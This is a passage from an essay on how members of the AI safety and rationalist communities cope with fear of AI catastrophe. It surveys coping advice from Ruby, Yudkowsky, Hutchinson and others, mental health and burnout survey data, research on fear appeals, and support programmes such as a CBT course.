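| Opioid overdose (US average) | 1.5% |
| AI apocalypse, as supposed | 2% |
| Cancer | 14% |

People have children despite the other risks in the table, and he thought they could treat this one the same way. But most readers who needed comfort did not think the chance was 2%. The compilers noted that his main argument depends on the chance of near-term doom being fairly small, perhaps under 40%. The comparison with cancer also ignores that cancer mostly kills people late in life and leaves their families alive.

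Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of the AI company Anthropic, called the situation "very scary indeed" in "Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI", but was fairly confident that at least some of the work ahead would help. The compilers added that readers were allowed to believe that alignment would turn out fine by default. This is good advice for people who find the reasons convincing, but for anyone else it comes close to choosing a belief because it is comfortable, which Ruby had warned against.

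Valentine also thought that alarming ideas spread well, but unlike Mills, he did not conclude that the danger was smaller than people said. This was safer, because an idea that spreads well can still be true.

### Looking at it or looking away

By April 2025 Ruby had decided that his six points were still sound but did not cover how people could live with the expectation that everyone they loved would die within a decade or two. He had become a parent the year before, and guessed that there was a 3% or 5% chance things would go well. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) compares the situation to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everybody has the illness.

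Ruby adapted his two-step method from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings and keep acting on their values. First, people let the feelings be there, since he thinks nearly every emotion is tolerable and struggling against it makes it worse. They accept the feeling, but not the state of the world that caused it. Then they go after whatever good they can still get. If a fire burned $999,000 of your million dollars, Ruby asks, would you burn the last thousand? He rules out trying to feel better by believing something false or by filling one's attention with distractions.

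In the comments, one reader worried that people like this might come to treat thinking about doom as a duty and use mental rituals to keep the belief strong. As an exercise in the other direction, the reader suggested spending a few minutes privately making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero.

Michelle Hutchinson takes nearly the opposite view of attention in *feelings about the end of the world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Her friends reacted differently to the prospect, and one compared living with it to crossing a very high glass bridge, where everything is normal until he looks down. Reading *AI 2027* left Hutchinson in tears, and she feared she would break if she stared too hard at the possibility of her son not growing up. So she studies the risks but lets herself look away from the sadness, because she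 sees her duty as improving the world, not feeling its sorrow. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of going blind looking at it.

Ruby and Hutchinson both want to know the truth about AI, but they disagree about whether a person can safely feel all the emotions it brings up. Ruby claims that almost any emotion is tolerable, while Hutchinson fears that one of hers isn't. Both are drawing on their own experience, so there may be no general answer.

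### Deciding to stay sane

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described three ways he copes, though he doubted they would help anyone else. First, as a fiction writer, he finds the character who goes mad as the world ends a boring cliché, and he declines to play that part. Second, he remembers that the end of the world is not about him. Third, he decides to stay sane. He thinks people partly do what they expect themselves to do, so he avoids telling himself that breaking down would be the natural response. He compares this to getting out of bed by picturing himself getting up and letting his body follow.

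He summed up the lesson as "Sanity is a skill issue", meaning that people can hope to solve the problem, not that they should feel bad about having it. He made an exception for people whose brains underproduce some chemical, who may do better with medication. He also accepted that some suffering may involve no decision, like the pain of touching a hot stove. This fits "Feeling Rational" well enough, since he allows for grief and objects only to the drama people add to it.

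Kaj Sotala, another longtime member, replied that the harder problem is that people no longer know what a sane response would be. Those who had hoped to leave a mark on the world don't know what to live for if the world won't survive. One answer was that staying still and dying quietly is better than going crazy, and that people can replace this plan as soon as they think of a better one. This answer meets Yudkowsky's standard, but it doesn't give the people Sotala described anything to live for.

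By April 2026, a LessWrong post called *dying with whimsy* had tried to offer a way of living with the fear. Its author expected AI to transform the world within one to four years and put the chance of doom at about even. The post advised readers to do whatever useful work they could without burning out, and otherwise to have fun by singing karaoke, taking the trip or wearing the cat ears they had always wanted to wear. It also told them to spend money on improving their lives, while admitting that the change might come about ten years later than expected. Readers who take this advice should probably keep enough money for those ten years. A commenter liked the spirit of the post but thought it counterproductive to talk as if doom were nearly certain.

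C. S. Lewis had given similar advice about the atomic bomb, in a passage that somebody read aloud at a Bay Area winter gathering in December 2022. He hoped people would be playing tennis and bathing their children when the bomb came, not huddled together "like frightened sheep". Ruby liked the passage but objected that Lewis wrote as though nobody could do anything about the bomb, whereas ordinary citizens can at least lobby their governments about AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the podcaster Spencer Greenberg described an attitude that leaves room for action, that of a patient who accepts that they will probably die and still does everything they can to improve the odds.

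### Where the fear comes from

When Ruby reviewed "Here's the exit", he was not convinced that people have to overcome their terror before they can do useful work, and he disliked Valentine's theatrical style. But he thought the practical advice was pretty good, because noticing a feeling in the body without fighting it is much like what he recommends.

The writers disagree about what the feeling is. Ruby takes it to be grief and fear about AI, and writes that he wants to stop feeling bad only if the world gets better. Most of the others also assume that the fear is about AI, and advise people on how to live with it. Yudkowsky is a partial exception, since he thinks some of the distress comes from people's expectations of themselves. Valentine says the feeling comes from older pain that the mind has attached to AI.

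This would matter most if the news about AI became very good. If Ruby is right about his own fear, it should then fade. If Valentine is right about somebody's fear, that person would feel better for a while and then find another catastrophe to worry about. People who have already worried about several catastrophes in turn have some reason to try Valentine's advice first, while someone who was calm until they read *AGI Ruin* has much less.

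## How common were anxiety and burnout, and does fear harm the work?

One reader of "Here's the exit", who knew nobody in the field, asked how bad things were and whether people were actually having breakdowns over AI. In the thread, some commenters described spiralling badly and recovering, one spoke of many psychotic breakdowns around the field, and others said they had never felt distressed. Under "Death With Dignity", the reader whom the post had brought to tears guessed that facing doom every day hurt something like 10 to 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", but admitted to not knowing much about researchers' states of mind.

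Someone added a poll to the comments on Valentine's post, asking whether his description matched readers' experience. People voted by marking their agreement with one of several answers. The poll can show whether the description fit anyone besides Valentine, but it can't be used to estimate how common the experience was in the field, because the voters had all chosen to read a long post about AI terror and its comments.

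Anna Salamon had seen far more cases than most commenters. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she wrote that over 12 years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to believe that AI might soon transform the world. She guessed that this often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion would. Some stopped believing that they should have rest, free time or plenty of sleep. They agonised over buying a hot cocoa because the money now had an important use, or went to the beach because it was on a to-do list and couldn't enjoy their friends' company there. But Salamon didn't count how many had these troubles, and people who were coping well had less reason to talk to her about it.

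The disruption doesn't always last. Ben Pace, who went on to work on LessWrong, commented that as a student he spent about six months opening every meeting with a list of 10 to 15 topics and trying to rank them by usefulness, which put many people off. He later called such difficulties "transitional problems" and said the overall effect on his life had been strongly positive. He would have counted as struggling if surveyed that year, but as thriving a few years later.

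### What surveys measured

No published survey seems to have measured anxiety or burnout among alignment researchers in 2022. The closest evidence comes from surveys of people in effective altruism (EA), many of whom worry about AI.

*EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* covers 303 people who answered Danica Willbanks's 2018 survey. About 71% had a diagnosed mental disorder or thought they had one. The analysis concluded that either effective altruism or the survey was attracting people with such disorders, and that the data couldn't show which. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems among 352 respondents, but it aimed to learn about people who were struggling, so it doesn't give a rate for the whole movement either.

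*EA Survey 2022* included a question about how involvement in EA had affected people's mental health. It had 3,567 respondents, some of whom answered after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, the month of Valentine's post. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that most respondents called the effect neutral or good. People who focused on long-term causes, which include AI risk, did not differ significantly from people who focused on nearer ones. The team warned that the results probably missed anyone who had left the movement after a bad experience. Because the question was about EA as a whole, a small group in serious trouble over AI would also barely change the results. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that most people who took AI risk seriously in 2022 felt that the community had damaged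 their mental health.

The most relevant figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg's team ran for an interview 80,000 Hours published in July 2026. The team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. The median respondent ticked six psychological difficulties from a list. Burnout affected 59%, guilt 56%, and anxiety or worry 54%. Some 52% said their difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately. Very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

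*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a forum post from the same year, treats these figures as a rough guide to AI safety, though its writer had not checked the AI safety respondents separately. The writer also noted that people with difficulties may have been more likely to respond. A commenter asked whether the rates were unusual at all, and used a chatbot to find comparable figures for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers:

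| Difficulty | High-impact causes, 2026 | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely (during the pandemic) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
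| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving over mental health |

The studies asked different questions, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The commenter suspected that AI safety had become a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. People in the field might prefer to blame their anxiety and burnout on the fate of the world because that explanation is more flattering.

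Somebody replied that academics have low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar rates of distress would mean that the subject itself was causing harm. But many AI safety jobs are insecure too. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. Among 647 people who had completed such fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. MATS, a training programme, followed up 18 of its researchers five months after their extended fellowships ended and found that about 17% were unemployed.

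This explanation doesn't require terror of AI or an old emotional wound, and it fits the survey quite well. The most common complaints, trouble switching off and imposter syndrome, could come from any demanding job. Only 22% of respondents reported a fear of death. Some of the burnout may still come from the stakes, since it is harder to stop working for the day if you think everyone might die, but we can't tell how much from the survey.

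### Is it older distress?

Kaj Sotala had described something like Valentine's theory two years earlier, in the comments on Salamon's post. He recognised most of the disruptions on her list from his own life, and traced them to strong feelings of guilt, obligation and worthlessness. He had the same feelings when a depressed friend relied on him for help. He would ask himself what right he had to rest when the friend was so much worse off, just as he had asked how he could rest when the world was in danger. His troubles went away more fully only once he found ways to deal with those feelings.

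Sotala's account is better evidence than Valentine's mass-shooting example, because one person had the same reaction with and without AI. But Sotala thought the ideas had also harmed him, by giving the part of him that felt worthless new arguments and removing his defences against it. In particular, he could never say he had done enough under an ethics that judges people by how much good they do, because he could always do more. He suspected he would have had a milder version of the same trouble without the older feelings. He also thought people with such feelings were especially drawn to communities that promise self-improvement, which would make the pattern more common on LessWrong than elsewhere.

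Research on climate change gives this some support. Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,338 people in Britain in 2020 and found that those with more general anxiety also had more anxiety about the climate. Valentine's theory predicts this, but it would also happen if anxious people react more strongly to every threat, including real ones. Only 4.6% of the sample had notable climate anxiety, though many more were concerned about the climate. This suggests that believing in a large, slow danger is seldom enough by itself to make people very distressed.

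A better test would measure people's anxiety before they heard the arguments about AI and then follow them for several years. If Valentine is right, nearly everyone who became terrified should have been in some pain at the start. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that earlier distress makes some people more vulnerable. It doesn't show that this is true of everyone who is terrified, or that their fear isn't really about AI.

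### Does fear make the work worse?

Greenberg argued that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, but is bad for their health and judgement if it lasts for years. He compared this to Olympic training, where even an athlete who cares only about winning has to rest because constant strain leads to injury. Rodriguez found this hard to accept because she felt that fear and guilt made her work as hard as she wanted to. Greenberg conceded that harsh self-criticism often produces results, but thought it did a lot of psychological harm and could lead to burnout. When he asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she decided she would turn it way down, but not to zero.

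The survey partly supports Greenberg, since about half the respondents thought their difficulties were hurting their work. But the question covered every difficulty on the list, including loneliness and imposter syndrome, and people may misjudge their own productivity. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* reports an estimate by the AI model Claude Fable 5 that the total loss is 6 to 7% of the field's output, with a likely range of 3 to 13%. This is a guess based on the same small survey.

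A commenter objected to treating this figure as a pure loss, because the belief that makes people anxious, that the stakes are enormous and too few others are helping, also leads them to make large career changes and work hard. If they stopped believing it, they might feel better but also do less. One reader enjoyed what Valentine called the game, and reported more motivation and self-confidence while playing it. Yudkowsky's experience is mixed evidence, since the period when he tried hardest also burnt him out to some degree.

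Psychologists have studied fear as a motivator mostly through fear appeals, which are messages that frighten people to change what they do. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals, with about 27,000 participants. Messages that aroused more fear had more influence on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of those who didn't. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. Fear appeals worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one.

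So the general claim that fear makes people act badly is wrong. But a typical fear appeal asks for something simple and well understood, such as a medical test, whereas alignment research takes years and nobody knows which approach will work. Yudkowsky's essays also left out what makes fear appeals most effective, because he told readers that the danger was extreme and that he had no good plan. Whitmarsh and colleagues studied fear that people already had, which is closer to the situation on LessWrong, and found that climate anxiety was associated with some kinds of environmental action but not others. None of this research tested Valentine's central claim, that frightened people think less clearly about a hard technical problem.

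The reader who proposed comparing "doom mode" with "sober mode" had the right idea, but there is no sign that anyone has tried it. It would be hard to do well, because an experimenter can frighten people for an afternoon, but Valentine was talking about a habit that lasts for years, and useful progress on alignment may take just as long to recognise. A more practical version would offer some researchers help with their anxiety straight away, put others on a waiting list, and a year later have judges compare their work without knowing who was in which group.

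Taking action may also ease the fear or change what it is about. Some of Greenberg's respondents said that starting concrete work had eased their anxiety. In *Sam's Shortform*, a LessWrong member describes anxiety over extinction that grew for about a year from March 2023. Sam now feels "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't", but the anxiety is about things like talking to people and preparing presentations. Valentine would have told someone in Sam's position to get sober before trying to help, but helping seems to have been part of Sam's recovery.

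### What help people have offered

The best-documented programme is the CBT Lab, an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. According to Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week*, groups of five or six people meet for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks, led by a volunteer trained by a clinical psychologist. They follow a workbook, support each other between sessions, and pay what they can, which may be nothing. Most participants work on EA causes or hope to, including some in AI safety.

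Rethink Wellbeing, which runs the course, reports that participants' wellbeing rose by 16% and their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by roughly 20 to 30%. Participants also reported gaining the equivalent of about eight working hours a week. The organisation gives no figures for similar people who didn't take part. People tend to sign up when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved somewhat anyway. The results are encouraging, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the course.

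Other help seems to go unused. A coach who had worked with the EA community for nearly five years wrote in 2026 that, outside conferences, only about a dozen people had enquired and fewer than half of those had become clients. One directory listed 80 coaches and therapists. The coach concluded that help was both needed and available, but that the people who needed it weren't asking for it. The post that prompted this comment suggested changes that don't depend on people asking, such as training managers to support their staff and admiring people less for overworking.

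Climate activists had faced the problem earlier. In the "Death With Dignity" thread, a member of the protest group Scientist Rebellion wrote that despair had paralysed so many members that it became one of the main threats to their activism. The group began to treat mental health as a resource and set up task forces and training to protect it. Members ask themselves which tasks give them energy, which harm them, and how their work would have to change for them to continue for another ten years. The activist said that this was working and burnout had fallen, but gave no numbers. The group had also found that people didn't need optimism to keep going, which may be the most useful lesson for readers who share Yudkowsky's view of the odds.

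### How far the fear had spread by 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a very similar May 2024 post announcing a resignation from OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

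Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the response, because the public had already turned against the data centres that AI runs on. In one poll, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Two other polls found that at least 71% opposed having one nearby. These polls measured opposition to construction, and people can oppose a data centre without having thought about extinction. The number of views doesn't measure fear either, since it includes people who disagreed with Coxon or just scrolled past.

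When one survey asked AI researchers what single thing about AI worried them most, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. Some of the others may also have feared it, but the question asked only for their greatest worry.
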